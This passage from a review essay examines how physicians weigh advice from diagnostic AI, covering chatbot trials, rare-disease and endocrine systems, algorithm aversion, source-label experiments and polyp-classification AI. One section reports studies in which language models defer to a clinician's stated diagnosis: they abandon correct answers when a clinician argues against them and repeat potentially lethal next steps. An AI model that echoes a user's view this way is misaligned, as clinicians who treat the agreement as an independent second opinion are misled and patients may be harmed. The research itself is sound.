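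A better model can't explain why these physicians gained more than those in the 2024 trial, because the AI alone scored about the same in both trials, as did the unassisted physicians. Everett and colleagues credit the collaborative design, but several things differed between the trials. Every physician had to consult the AI, and a facilitator first demonstrated how. The physicians were also more used to such tools, with 39% using generative AI every week, compared with 16% in the earlier trial. No group worked with an ordinary chatbot, so it's impossible to tell from this trial which difference mattered.

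### Recommendations that physicians saw but left out

A more recent randomised study, from April 2026 and now included in *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025), tracked whether the AI's suggestions appeared in physicians' answers. The cases came from 100 questions that Stanford doctors had sent to specialists about their patients, with details changed to protect the patients' identities. Each of 101 generalist physicians wrote plans for six cases. They used conventional resources for two, a chat window with GPT-5.4 for two, and any resource they liked, including commercial medical AI, for the other two.

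An automated grader compared each plan with a list of possible actions that specialists had rated from harmful to essential. The score, called F1, is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of recommended actions that were appropriate) and recall (the share of appropriate actions that were recommended), so it is low if either is low. For example, a plan with 90% precision and 50% recall scores 64%. Actions with more serious consequences counted for more. Unlike the scoring in the management trial, this scheme penalised bad recommendations.

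Physicians scored higher with access to AI than without it, but still below the leading models working alone. When they chatted with the AI, they sent an average of 1.8 messages per case. Those who sent more did not score higher, although they may have done so on harder cases.

The transcripts contained many appropriate recommendations that the physicians had left out of their plans. Wu and colleagues calculated how the plans would have scored if each physician had added everything GPT-5.4 recommended in the chat. The combined plans would have scored higher than both the physicians' actual plans and GPT-5.4's answers in the same chats.

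Adding all of the AI's suggestions to a plan takes no judgement. The physician would have copied the bad suggestions along with the good ones and lost precision, but she would still have done better overall because she and the AI had missed different things. This would be complementarity, at least compared with GPT-5.4 as the physicians had prompted it. The calculation doesn't show that the combined plans would have beaten the best model with the researchers' own prompt.

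The score may exaggerate how much worse the physicians did than the chatbot alone. The grader counted an action as missing if the plan only implied it, and a physician who always arranges a follow-up visit may not bother to write that down. The specialists rated harm to the patient but not cost or inconvenience, so a plan that included every reasonable test would do well.

Copying the AI's plan unchanged is also risky. Across the 24 main AI systems that Wu and colleagues tested, the advice could have led to severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. More than 80% of these errors were omissions, which a physician can correct by adding what is missing.

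### Not asking, not reading and not adopting

A physician can fail to benefit from a chatbot because she doesn't consult it, doesn't read its answer, or reads a good recommendation and rejects it. Of the studies here, the one by Wu and colleagues does the most to separate these failures.

The physicians could use AI for 404 of the 606 plans, but they sent messages to GPT-5.4 for only 222 of these, and used a different AI product for some of the others. Physicians who used any AI scored considerably higher than those who didn't, but this comparison was not randomised, and the two groups may have differed in skill or in the difficulty of their cases.

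The transcripts show which recommendations GPT-5.4 made, so the researchers could tell whether a physician never received a suggestion or received it and left it out. But they could not tell whether she had skipped the paragraph containing it or had considered and rejected it. To find out, researchers would need to track physicians' eye movements, as Kundel and Nodine did with X-rays, or require physicians to accept or reject each suggestion, as the German screening software did with its alerts.

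These failures call for different remedies. If physicians don't ask the chatbot, the software could show its advice automatically. If they don't read the answers, shorter ones might help. If they read good advice and reject it, they may need a reason to believe it or better evidence of the AI's record.

Everett and colleagues eliminated the first failure by requiring every physician to submit the case. Their results also suggest that a chatbot can influence physicians without a long conversation. In the AI-second group, 14 of the 43 physicians wrote nothing to the AI beyond the required input, yet all 14 changed their answers after seeing its analysis.

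### Errors corrected and correct answers abandoned

Two studies from 2026 also gave physicians the AI's output without their having to ask, and measured how often it changed their answers for better or worse. In *RareLens*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested a system that combines several LLMs' answers to recognise and manage rare diseases. Twenty-three physicians from 10 hospitals worked through 1,287 cases, 371 of which involved a rare disease. They had to decide whether a rare disease was likely, name it, confirm the diagnosis after further tests, choose a treatment and predict the outcome. They gave their own answers before seeing the system's.

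RareLens alone got every step right in 21.3% of the rare-disease cases (about 79), assisted physicians in 10.0% (about 37) and unassisted physicians in 0.8% (about 3). Chen and colleagues note that this fits a pooled analysis of 106 experiments, in which people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone.

At the screening step, physicians who saw the output corrected 49.8% of their errors and changed 7.3% of their correct answers to wrong ones. The net benefit was smaller than these rates suggest because physicians were already right in roughly 980 of the 1,287 cases before seeing the output, which works out to about 150 errors corrected and 70 introduced. At the first attempt to name the disease, where physicians could list five candidates, they corrected 47.4% of their errors and changed 4.8% of their correct answers to wrong ones.

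Much of the gap between assisted physicians and RareLens arose at screening, where RareLens alone recognised 78% of the rare-disease cases, compared with 57% for assisted physicians and 37% for unassisted ones. Assisted physicians came fairly close to the AI once they suspected a rare disease. Among the cases each had recognised, RareLens included the correct disease in its five candidates 67% of the time, compared with 57% for assisted physicians and 19% for unassisted ones.

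But RareLens alone also raised more false alarms. The published accuracy figures imply that it wrongly flagged at least 140 of the 916 patients without a rare disease, while unassisted physicians flagged at most about 70. Assistance barely changed the physicians' false-alarm rate. The 21.3% and 10.0% figures cover only patients with rare diseases, so they don't reflect these false alarms. As in the London mammography study, the AI alone found more disease partly by flagging more people.

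*Human–AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (Huang, Ling and colleagues, 2026) tested PULSE, a system that searches the medical literature for evidence about the diagnoses it proposes. On 82 difficult cases of hormonal disease, PULSE's first diagnosis was right 57.3% of the time, compared with 34.6% for junior specialists working alone. Five of these specialists then reviewed PULSE's output and diagnosed the same cases again. All five improved, reaching accuracies between 47.6% and 56.1%, but remained less accurate than PULSE alone.

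The five specialists corrected between 35.4% and 47.2% of their initial errors and, according to Huang and colleagues, rarely abandoned a correct diagnosis. PULSE was itself wrong on 35 of the 82 cases and could not directly correct an error on those, so a correction rate below half does not by itself show that the specialists resisted its advice. Each specialist's final diagnosis was wrong in only 4 to 10 of the 47 cases that PULSE got right, and right in no more than 3 of the 35 that it got wrong. The specialists discounted the advice only slightly, but they finished below the AI because they rejected a few of its correct answers and corrected even fewer of its mistakes.

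Another three junior specialists and three residents (doctors still in training) saw PULSE's output together with the case. They agreed with it less often, and their accuracy ranged more widely, from 45.1% to 62.2%. The highest score was only four cases better than that of PULSE alone, and with so few doctors the difference could be chance. Neither this comparison nor the trial by Everett and colleagues shows that doctors do worse on average when they see the AI's view first.

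### When the physician's opinion changes the AI's answer

Unlike the X-ray AI's predictions, a chatbot's answer can change if the physician mentions her own diagnosis. Everett and colleagues saw this in a sample of 58 cases. The AI's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of cases when she had answered first, compared with 3% when the AI had gone first. The researchers had told the model to disregard the physician's answers in its own analysis.

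Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, gave 61 published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* to eight models in 21 configurations. Each model analysed each case alone, and then again with a clinician's list of diagnoses and next steps.

When the list they were given contained the correct diagnosis, the models included it in their answers 20.4 percentage points more often than they had alone. Some of this gain probably came from copying. When the list left out the correct diagnosis, the models included it 5.4 points less often on average. The rate fell by 29.8 points for GPT-4o, a model from 2024, but barely fell for Gemini 3 Pro. Lopez and colleagues also reanalysed the physicians' answers from the trial by Everett and colleagues. GPT-4o's list shared at least three diagnoses with the physician's in 8%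 of runs when it was given only the case, and in 79% when it was also given the physician's answers.

Such agreement can mislead a physician. Suppose she tells the chatbot she suspects a blood clot in the lung, and it puts a clot at the top of its list. If it would have done so whether or not the patient had a clot, because she mentioned one, the answer has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change her mind. If she treats the answer as an independent second opinion, she counts her own evidence twice.

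A physician may make a chatbot's advice worse by how she asks for it, for example by suggesting a wrong diagnosis first. Nobody does this in the AI-alone arm of a trial. An assisted physician can therefore do worse than the AI alone even if she gives the advice exactly the right weight.

Some of the misleading lists included next steps that experts judged could kill the patient. Across 20 runs, GPT-4o repeated 78% of these steps at least once, and Gemini 3 Pro at its high reasoning setting repeated 11%.

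Models that resisted bad arguments also tended to resist good ones. When a clinician argued for a plausible but wrong alternative, GPT-4o abandoned a correct diagnosis 97% of the time, while the versions of GPT-5 that reasoned before answering did so 6% to 7% of the time. When those GPT-5 versions were wrong and the clinician argued for the right diagnosis, they accepted it only 26% to 28% of the time.

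When a clinician gave GPT-5 (without extended reasoning) a misleading list of diagnoses, the share of cases in which the model included the correct diagnosis fell from 75.5% to 65.1%. The share recovered when the clinician began her message by saying that she was not confident in her reasoning, and the model still benefited from correct lists.

A physician can also ask for the AI's analysis before giving her own view, but it may sway her. Software could keep the two opinions independent by running the model on the case alone and hiding the result until she has committed to an answer. The RareLens study used a similar setup, and the assisted physicians still did much worse than the AI.

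### What written cases can't show about patients

In all these studies, the AI received the same written facts as the physician. That removes her main advantage in a clinic, where she can examine the patient, ask another question or notice that he is unlikely to come back for a scan. Goh and colleagues point out that clinicians had selected and summarised the facts in their cases, whereas with a real patient someone must first find out which facts matter. The AI alone would need someone to do that work. A physician may be right to discount advice from an AI that has only her brief description of the patient.

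A marking scheme also doesn't measure the effect on a patient's health, and none of these studies followed patients. A physician who leaves out a test that specialists would have ordered loses points, even if the patient would have been no worse off without it.

The mix of cases matters too. In the RareLens study, 29% of patients had a rare disease, compared with an estimated 3.5% to 5.9% of the population. In a clinic where 4% of patients had a rare disease, at most about 1 in 6 of the system's flags would be correct if its error rates stayed the same. Physicians who had learned from the study's cases to follow the system would send many healthy people for tests.

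The evidence on diagnosis also rests on fewer cases than one might expect from the number of trials. The 2024 trial and the one by Everett and colleagues used the same six cases, and the AI alone scored about 90% in both. These scores show that GPT-4 did consistently well on those six cases, but they are much weaker evidence of how it would do on others.

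## The same advice labelled as coming from AI or from a human expert

A physician who leaves out a chatbot's good suggestion might have left out the same suggestion from a colleague. We can't tell from the chatbot trials, which didn't compare the chatbot's advice with a colleague's. In the London mammography study, the arbitrating pairs dropped more of the AI's flags than the human reader's, but the AI and the reader had flagged different women. To find out whether doctors object to AI in particular, researchers have to keep the advice the same and vary only its stated source.

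In a source-label experiment, researchers give all participants the same advice about the same patients, but randomly tell some that it came from an AI and others that it came from a person. Because the labels are random, any difference between the groups that is too large to be explained by chance must be due to the label.

Doctors could treat the two labels differently without being prejudiced. A doctor may believe AI systems are less accurate than experts, so a good experiment gives both sources the same track record. She may also think an AI reads X-rays differently from her and makes different mistakes. As the first section explained, advice that overlaps less with her own evidence deserves more weight, so she could reasonably give an AI more weight than an equally accurate radiologist.

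### CHEST-AI and Dr. S. Johnson

Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, tested 265 physicians at hospitals in the United States and Canada. Of these, 138 were radiologists and 127 worked in internal or emergency medicine, where doctors often look at chest X-rays but have less training in reading them. All reviewed the same eight patient cases, each with a chest X-ray, a short history, a list of findings and a suggested diagnosis.

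Human experts prepared all the advice, but the researchers told some participants that it came from CHEST-AI, a deep-learning model, and the others that it came from Dr. S. Johnson, an experienced radiologist. They described both as having a record "on par with experts in the field". Each participant had the same adviser for all eight patients, so they could not compare the two.

Each participant received correct advice for six patients and wrong but plausible advice for the other two, chosen at random. Participants said whether they agreed with the suggested diagnosis and, if not, gave their own. They also used a seven-point scale to say how much they agreed with the findings, how useful these were, how much they trusted the source, and whether they would consult it again.

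Radiologists rated the advice about half a point higher when it was labelled as coming from a human expert, Dr. Johnson, than when it was labelled as coming from AI. Among the other physicians the difference was 0.2 points, which could be due to chance. The label had no significant effect on the accuracy of the final diagnoses in either group.

Average accuracy is a poor measure of how much the physicians used the advice. A doctor who follows an AI less will reject more of its correct diagnoses but also accept fewer of its wrong ones, and the two effects partly cancel. A better measure is how much more accurate physicians were with correct advice than with wrong advice. Gaube and colleagues found no significant difference in this gap between the two labels either (p = 0.39 for radiologists and 0.11 for the others). But each participant received only two pieces of wrong advice, so the study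 could have missed a modest effect.

The radiologists rated advice lower when it was labelled as coming from AI, but they did not noticeably use it less. Gaube and colleagues suggest that the difference in ratings may have been too small to change a diagnosis, or that the ratings did not reflect what the radiologists really thought. The questions may also be part of the explanation, because two of the four were about the source in general. A radiologist could give CHEST-AI low marks on both while agreeing that this particular patient had a collapsed lung. A hospital that relied on a survey of trust would have wrongly expected these radiologists to follow advice from the AI less than advice from a colleague.

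Both groups were about 40% more accurate with correct advice than with wrong advice. For the two patients with wrong advice, 28% of the radiologists got both diagnoses wrong and 28% got both right. Among the other physicians, 42% got both wrong and 17% got both right. A physician who agreed with every suggestion would have diagnosed six of the eight patients correctly, but 28% of the other physicians got four or fewer right, so each of them must have rejected at least two correct diagnoses.

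### When all the advice was correct

Two years later, the same group repeated the experiment with 223 physicians, 106 of them radiologists (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023, *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*). The patients and the two labels were the same, but this time all the advice was correct. For half of the patients, arrows on the X-ray pointed to the area behind the diagnosis. The analysis covers six of the eight patients because one X-ray was normal and a technical fault removed the arrows from another.

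When all the advice is correct, a physician's accuracy is the share of it she accepts. On X-rays without arrows, the odds of accepting the advice were about twice as high with the AI label as with the human one (odds ratio 2.1, 95% confidence interval 1.2 to 3.6). With arrows, the published model implies a ratio of about 1.2. When the two groups were analysed separately, radiologists did about 3% better with the AI label and the other physicians about 4% better, but neither difference was statistically significant. The results are therefore modest evidence that physicians preferred advice labelled as AI, and they show no sign of aversion to it.

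The paper's abstract says that physicians rated the AI's advice higher, but its results don't support this. The average ratings differed by 0.02 points among radiologists and by 0.04 points, in the opposite direction, among the other physicians. Radiologists were about 0.3 points out of seven more confident in their own diagnoses when the advice was labelled as coming from AI. Gaube and colleagues suggest that the radiologists may have assumed that an AI examines an X-ray differently from a person, so its agreement would be a better check on their own reading. That would be sensible if the assumption were true, but a human expert had prepared the advice in this study.

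Even with the human label, radiologists rejected 12% of the correct diagnoses that came without arrows, so a study can't show aversion to AI just by reporting how often doctors rejected correct AI advice. *Artificial Intelligence-assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* (2025), on Barrett's oesophagus (a change in the lining of the gullet that can lead to cancer), reports that examiners disregarded correct AI advice in nearly 16% of cases and offers algorithm aversion as a possible explanation. But those examiners might have disregarded correct advice from a colleague just as often.

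### Losing confidence in an algorithm after it errs

The term "algorithm aversion" comes from *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015). In the paper's first experiment, 361 people used application data to predict how well business students had done. Some first watched a statistical model make 15 predictions and saw the true result after each one. Others made 15 predictions themselves, did both, or did neither. Everyone then chose whether their bonus for the next ten predictions would depend on the model's accuracy or their own.

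The model was more accurate than the participants, but people who had seen its predictions were less likely to choose it. Their average confidence in it was 2.5 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.0 among people who had seen no predictions. Seeing their own mistakes did not significantly lower people's confidence in themselves. Across five experiments, 741 people saw the model and a human make predictions side by side, and 610 of them saw the model do better. As a group, they were still among the least likely to bet on it.

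The two X-ray experiments roughly test whether doctors react the same way, since only the first included wrong advice. Gaube and colleagues compared the ratings of correct advice without arrows. The AI's average was 4.96 in the experiment with errors and 5.28 in the one without, while Dr. Johnson's was 5.28 and 5.26. The errors therefore seem to have lowered doctors' opinion of the AI but not of the human, as Dietvorst and colleagues would predict.

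This comparison is weak, however, because it involves different physicians two years apart. The participants also had no feedback, so an error could lower their opinion of the adviser only if they spotted it themselves. The 2021 data could provide a better test. The patients appeared in random order, so participants would have seen two pieces of correct advice, on average, before the first wrong one. If errors lowered the AI's ratings, the gap between the two labels should appear only after the first wrong advice. There is also little evidence that the errors changed what physicians did, since the share of correct advice they accepted did not differ significantly between the two experiments (p = 0.09).

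In one hospital system, however, radiologists became less likely to reject an AI's positive findings as they gained experience with it. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists as they began to use an AI that detects pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lung. The study covers more than 100,000 scans. The radiologists rejected 30% of the AI's positive findings at first and 12% by the second year. They must have seen the AI make mistakes in that time, so rejections should have risen if seeing mistakes made them less willing to accept its findings.

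The fall could have other causes, such as better software or a change in which radiologists read the scans. It also does not show that the radiologists were using the AI better, because some of the findings they stopped rejecting may have been wrong. The average covers a wide range, from radiologists who rejected half of the AI's positive findings to others who accepted nearly all of them.

Dietvorst and colleagues made the forecasters choose the model for all ten predictions or for none, which may explain why the forecasters gave up on the model and the radiologists did not give up on the AI. A radiologist can accept one finding and reject the next, so she doesn't need to abandon the AI after a mistake. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its output even slightly. Doctors usually have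 more control than that because they make the final decision. The forecasters also saw the right answer after every prediction, whereas a doctor may never learn that the AI was wrong, or that she was wrong to overrule it.

### Algorithm appreciation and experts who discount everyone

People who haven't seen an algorithm fail often prefer its advice to a person's. In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) asked 202 people to guess someone's weight from a photograph, then told them that either an algorithm or a group of earlier participants had estimated 163 pounds. On average, people moved their guesses 45% of the way toward that estimate when they thought it came from an algorithm and 30% when they thought it came from people. In another experiment, 88% chose to base their bonus on an algorithm's estimate rather than another participant's, and 66% chose the algorithm's estimate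 over their own.

These results are compatible with algorithm aversion. Logg and colleagues point out that even in the experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, people who had not seen the model perform either preferred it or were indifferent. But the human advisers in these comparisons were ordinary participants, so the results don't show that people would prefer an algorithm to a specialist's opinion, which is the choice that matters in a hospital.

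Logg and colleagues gave the same tasks to 301 people recruited online and 70 national security professionals, most of whom worked for the US government. One task was to estimate the chance that Britain would formally begin leaving the European Union by July 2017. The online participants gave more weight to advice from an algorithm than to advice from people, while the professionals gave little weight to either. As a result, the professionals' forecasts were less accurate than the online participants' when the advice came from an algorithm. Logg and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why doctors resist algorithms.

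The behaviour of some doctors fits that account. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025) reports an online experiment with dermatologists. When their first answer was wrong and the AI's was right, they switched to the right answer in 139 of 1,384 cases (10%). When they were right and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer in 487 of 569 cases (86%). They rarely switched in either situation, which could be because they distrusted AI or because experts are reluctant to take advice from anyone. These figures alone can't show which.

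General practitioners behaved differently in a British experiment, on average giving a risk calculator's estimate and their own judgement equal weight. In *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement*, Pálfi, Arora and Kostopoulou (2022) showed them descriptions of hypothetical patients who might have cancer, along with the estimate of an established calculator. Unlike the students in Yaniv's experiments, the doctors did not discount the estimate much more when it contradicted their own judgement. One possible reason is that general practitioners don't pride themselves on putting a number on a patient's cancer risk, whereas dermatologists are trained to judge skin lesions by eye.

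The radiologists who read X-rays with advice labelled as coming from CHEST-AI or Dr. Johnson don't fit the account well either. If it were right, they would have given both advisers the same low weight. They did seem to treat the two alike when making a diagnosis, but they accepted much of the advice, including some that was wrong. Only the experts, not the less specialised physicians, clearly rated the AI below the human.

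### Chatbot answers and guesses about who wrote them

In several recent studies, clinicians judged written answers from chatbots and from people. These studies are weaker tests of the label's effect than the X-ray experiments because the researchers did not randomly label the same answer as coming from AI or from a person.

In *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert* (2025), licensed psychologists and psychotherapists rated psychological advice without knowing whether an AI or an expert had written it. They rated the AI's answers higher on two of three kinds of empathy and about the same on scientific quality. They could not tell which answers were the AI's, but about 94% preferred the advice they believed an expert had written. They may have assumed that an expert wrote the answers they liked, so this preference is not clear evidence of a strong bias against AI.

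Evaluators can sometimes identify AI advice even when its source is concealed. *Human vs. artificial intelligence* (2025) compared ChatGPT's and physicians' answers to questions about drug treatment. All three evaluators could reliably tell which answers were ChatGPT's, so any dislike of AI could still have affected their scores.

In *Real World Human-LLM Interactions* (Ben Shitrit, Idan and colleagues, 2026), five physicians at an Israeli hospital each put five real clinical problems to three AI systems and rated the answers, knowing which system had produced them. They later rated answers to 25 new problems without knowing whether an AI or a human researcher had written them. The AI answers had a median score of 4 out of 5 in both stages (p = 0.90).

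These physicians did not seem to mind knowing that an AI had written the answers, but the stages differed in more than the label. The problems were different, and in the first stage the physicians had questioned the AI themselves. In the second stage, they rated the human researchers' answers as more reliable and clearer than the AI's, though the difference in overall scores could be due to chance. A preference for human advice can therefore come from the advice itself, which is why a label experiment keeps the content the same.

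Doctors may also worry that colleagues will think less of them for using AI. In *Peer perceptions of clinicians using generative AI in medical decision-making* (2025), Yang, Dai and colleagues randomly assigned 276 clinicians to read one of three descriptions of a physician. On a seven-point scale of clinical skill, the clinicians gave an average of 5.9 to a physician who used no generative AI and 3.8 to one who used it as the main tool for decisions. The penalty was smaller if the physician used AI only to check a decision. But the study did not include a physician who relied mainly on a colleague's opinion, so some of the two-point penalty may reflect a low opinion of doctors who let anyone else decide for them.

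In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (2024), lay people rated identical medical advice as slightly less reliable and less empathetic when its label mentioned AI.

### How much of the discounting is about AI

Most of the discounting seems to apply to advice from anyone. In the experiments that varied only the label, physicians used advice labelled as AI about as much as the same advice labelled as a radiologist's, or slightly more. The London mammography study suggests something similar. Its arbitrating pairs dropped more correct flags on later-diagnosed cancers when the AI was the second reader, but even if distrust of AI explained the whole difference, about four-fifths of the losses would have occurred anyway.

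Clinicians react to AI as such most clearly in what they say about it. Radiologists rated the AI's advice lower in 2021, and clinicians in the study by Yang and colleagues thought less of a physician who relied on AI. Such opinions could affect whether a hospital buys a system or a doctor consults a chatbot at all. The X-ray experiments could not detect such effects because every participant received the advice automatically.

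The physicians in those experiments also saw the suggested diagnosis before committing to their own. The label might matter more to a doctor who has already reached a different conclusion and must decide whether she or the adviser is wrong. It might also matter more with a real patient, if the doctor expects a mistake made on an AI's advice to be harder to defend than one made on a colleague's.

Gaube and colleagues described their two advisers as equally good, so it was reasonable to give their advice equal weight. But when an AI is considerably more accurate than a colleague, as GPT-4 was on the cases in the diagnosis trial, a doctor who weights their advice equally relies too little on the AI, even if she has nothing against AI.

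## Endoscopists weighing AI advice on polyps

Endoscopists judging polyps from colonoscopy videos benefited more from AI advice than the radiologists who read chest X-rays. In a colonoscopy, an endoscopist passes a camera through the large bowel to look for polyps, which are small growths on its lining. Some are adenomas, which can turn into cancer, while others are harmless. Endoscopists usually remove nearly all of them, and a pathologist then examines the tissue under a microscope (histology). An endoscopist who could reliably tell the types apart by eye could leave harmless polyps in place, or discard the smallest ones after removal without paying a pathologist to examine them.

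*Experimental evidence of effective human–AI collaboration in medical decision-making* (Reverberi, Rigon and colleagues, 2022) tested whether AI advice helps with this judgement. Twenty-one endoscopists, ten of them experts, watched 504 short videos, each showing one lesion, and decided whether it was an adenoma. In the first session, the AI (GI Genius v3.0) only drew a box around the lesion. At least two weeks later, the endoscopists watched the same videos again with the AI's diagnosis on the screen. The right answers came from histology, whereas the chest X-ray experiment used a panel of doctors.

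### Did the team beat both partners?

Unassisted endoscopists were right 76.8% of the time and assisted endoscopists 80.2%. The AI's own accuracy is harder to measure because its label could change from frame to frame and it sometimes made no prediction. On average, an endoscopist found the AI's output unclear for 71 of the 504 videos. A computer program that interpreted the same output found fewer unclear cases.

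| Treatment of unclear answers | Unassisted endoscopist | Assisted endoscopist | AI alone, read by endoscopists | AI alone, read by a program |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Counted as errors | 76.8% | 80.2% | 72.9% | 79.3% |
| Left out | 78.1% | 81.8% | 84.9% | 84.5% |

The endoscopists' figures in the bottom row are calculated from the published breakdown by confidence. Reverberi and colleagues write in their abstract that the team outperformed both partners, which is true only in the top row. Neither row is quite fair. The top row counts every unclear AI output as a mistake, although a doctor who saw one could decide for herself. The bottom row leaves about 14% of the readings, probably hard ones, out of the AI's score, whereas endoscopists answered "uncertain" in only about 2%.

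A better comparison is with a simple rule under which each endoscopist adopts the AI's verdict when it is clear and otherwise keeps her unassisted answer. This rule would have matched the assisted endoscopists' accuracy if she were right on just over half of the lesions without a clear verdict. Even endoscopists' very low-confidence answers were right 64% of the time. At that rate the rule would have been about 82% accurate, so the assisted endoscopists probably lost a percentage point or two by not following the AI more often. They clearly did better than they had alone, but I doubt they beat the best simple use of the AI.

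### Right and wrong advice

The AI's advice multiplied an endoscopist's odds of a correct diagnosis by 3.48 when the advice was correct and by 0.54 when it was wrong. If an endoscopist working alone would be right 75% of the time, correct advice would raise that to about 91%. If she would be right half the time on the lesions the AI misdiagnoses, wrong advice would lower that to about 35%.

Across all lesions, the odds of a correct diagnosis rose by a factor of 1.39. Reverberi and colleagues explain this as seven correct diagnoses with the AI for every five without it, but this treats an odds ratio as a ratio of counts. The percentages give about 5.2 correct diagnoses for every five. The researchers' standard for safety was also lenient. Before collecting data, they predicted only that wrong advice would leave the odds of a correct diagnosis at 0.3 times their original level or higher.

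Less experienced endoscopists gained more from the AI's help than experts did (odds ratios of 1.61 and 1.15), and with it they did about as well as experts without it. But the AI influenced both groups to a similar degree, whereas the national security professionals gave little weight to advice from anyone. Wrong advice hurt the experts more, who more often accepted a mistaken "adenoma" label. Reverberi and colleagues consider that prudent, since it is safer to remove a harmless polyp than to leave an adenoma.

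### Whom to believe

GI Genius displayed no confidence score, so the endoscopists judged its confidence from how steadily the label stayed on the screen and how often it changed to "no prediction". After each video in the second session, they reported their own diagnosis and confidence, then the AI's diagnosis and how confident it had seemed.

The last two columns of this table show how often endoscopists switched to the AI's answer when their original diagnosis had disagreed with it.

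| Confidence | Unassisted endoscopist right | AI right | Switched, by endoscopist's original confidence | Switched, by AI's apparent confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Very low | 64% | 67% | 70% | 28% |
| Low | 69% | 72% | 74% | 44% |
| High | 81% | 86% | 67% | 83% |
| Very high | 85% | 91% | 60% | 89% |

The AI's confidence and the endoscopists' own confidence were both informative, and endoscopists made some use of both. They switched most readily when the AI seemed sure and somewhat less readily when they had been sure themselves. Reverberi and colleagues call this Bayesian-like because someone who follows Bayes' rule revises her belief most when her own evidence is weak and the adviser's is strong. They found a similar pattern when they combined each diagnosis and its confidence into a nine-point scale, from a firm belief that the lesion was not an adenoma to a firm belief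 that it was.

This pattern shows that the endoscopists adjusted in the right direction, but it doesn't show whether they adjusted by the right amount. A doctor who raised every likelihood ratio from the AI to the power 0.26, the weight estimated for the radiologists, would also switch more often when the AI was confident or when she was unsure. A doctor who counted the same visual evidence twice would do the same. Reverberi and colleagues did not estimate such weights or calculate the optimal combination, so their results don't rule out either automation neglect or signal dependence neglect.

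The AI's apparent confidence may also have had less influence than it seems. Endoscopists rated that confidence in the same session as their final diagnosis, and they may have thought the AI sounded sure because they agreed with it. They had rated their own confidence in a session at least two weeks earlier, so those ratings may not match how sure they felt the second time.

Some endoscopists would also have changed their answers without any advice, especially where they had been unsure. No group watched the videos twice without the AI, so these changes can't be subtracted from the switching rates. They distort the overall gain in accuracy less, because random changes should do as much harm as good. Practice could explain part of the gain, although the endoscopists received no feedback.

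### Differences from the chest X-ray task

The endoscopists answered one question about each lesion, and the AI suggested an answer to it. The radiologists had to give probabilities for a list of findings and use the AI's percentages to adjust their own. An endoscopist can follow a clear label without arithmetic, but she may then miss how strong the evidence is.

The video also gave endoscopists a cue that a still X-ray could not. If the AI's label flickered as the camera moved, they could discount it for that lesion. Reverberi and colleagues think this sign of reliability was the main reason for their result. But the radiologists had an explicit probability for each finding, and uncertain predictions still made them less accurate. To help doctors, a measure of the AI's confidence may therefore have to come in a form they can interpret correctly.

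Endoscopists may also know their own error rate better, because histology reports on the polyps they remove can show them when they were wrong, while radiologists often have no comparable check. In *Enhancing human-AI collaboration*, a review from Reverberi's group, Introzzi, Zonca and colleagues (2023) point out that the reports only help endoscopists who read them. An endoscopist who is sure that a polyp was an adenoma may never read its report.

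The study tested very little of this. It compared experts with non-experts and related switching to confidence, but it did not vary the number of questions, the form of the advice, the feedback or how steady the label was. The two experiments also measured different things, since becoming slightly less certain of a correct diagnosis counted against a radiologist but not against an endoscopist. This could explain some of the apparent difference between the two groups.

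### Advice that arrives after a diagnosis

Endoscopists resisted the AI more when they had just committed to an answer. In *Appropriate trust in artificial intelligence for the optical diagnosis of colorectal polyps* (2024), van der Zander and colleagues asked 23 endoscopists to diagnose 60 polyps, showed them the AI's prediction immediately afterwards, and let them revise. Accuracy rose from 69.3% to 76.6%, but the endoscopists switched to the AI's answer in only 36.5% of 501 disagreements. The average switching rate in the study by Reverberi and colleagues was about 69%.

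Van der Zander and colleagues also report that the endoscopists' final answer was correct in 244 of the disagreements. Together with the gain in accuracy, this implies that the AI was right in about 70% of the disagreements. The endoscopists seem to have followed it in roughly 40% of the disagreements in which it was right and 30% of those in which it was wrong. These estimates assume that they changed their answers only when they disagreed with the AI. If they had always adopted its answer, their accuracy would have been about 85%.

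A larger experiment found similar resistance to weaker advice. In *Evaluating the trust in artificial intelligence by endoscopists*, Thijssen, Schreuder and colleagues (2025) asked 78 endoscopists to look for early cancers in 35 videos, each shown first without the AI's diagnosis and then with it. The researchers made up the AI's diagnoses so that they detected 90% of the cancers and correctly cleared 70% of the other lesions. The endoscopists' accuracy rose from 71.4% to 73.7% with the AI's advice. In 10.7% of all diagnoses, they kept a wrong answer when the AI's was right, and in 4.7% they abandoned a right answer for the AI's wrong one. These figures imply that they accepted only about 40% of the AI's corrections to their wrong answers.

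Resistance to the AI's advice did less harm here. If the 35 videos contained the same share of cancers as the full test (28%), the simulated AI was right about 76% of the time, only two percentage points more often than the assisted endoscopists. Endoscopists who had been more accurate in a pretest were less likely to reject correct advice. This conflicts with the idea that skilled doctors are the most stubborn, although more accurate doctors also make fewer initial mistakes for correct advice to contradict.

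In the study by Reverberi and colleagues, endoscopists saw the AI's diagnosis while forming their opinion for the second time, and they may have forgotten their original answer. This timing may explain part of the difference between these studies. It can't explain why endoscopists did better than radiologists, because most of the radiologists also saw the AI's prediction before answering.

### The same AI in live colonoscopy

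In clinics, GI Genius has often given advice that deserved much less weight. Lagström, Bräuner and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic performance of real-time characterization in artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy*, tested the third generation of the system at four Danish centres. Among 184 polyps of up to 5 mm in the last part of the bowel, it labelled 93% of the adenomas correctly but only 33% of the other polyps. Its overall accuracy was 71%, compared with 63% for calling every polyp an adenoma.

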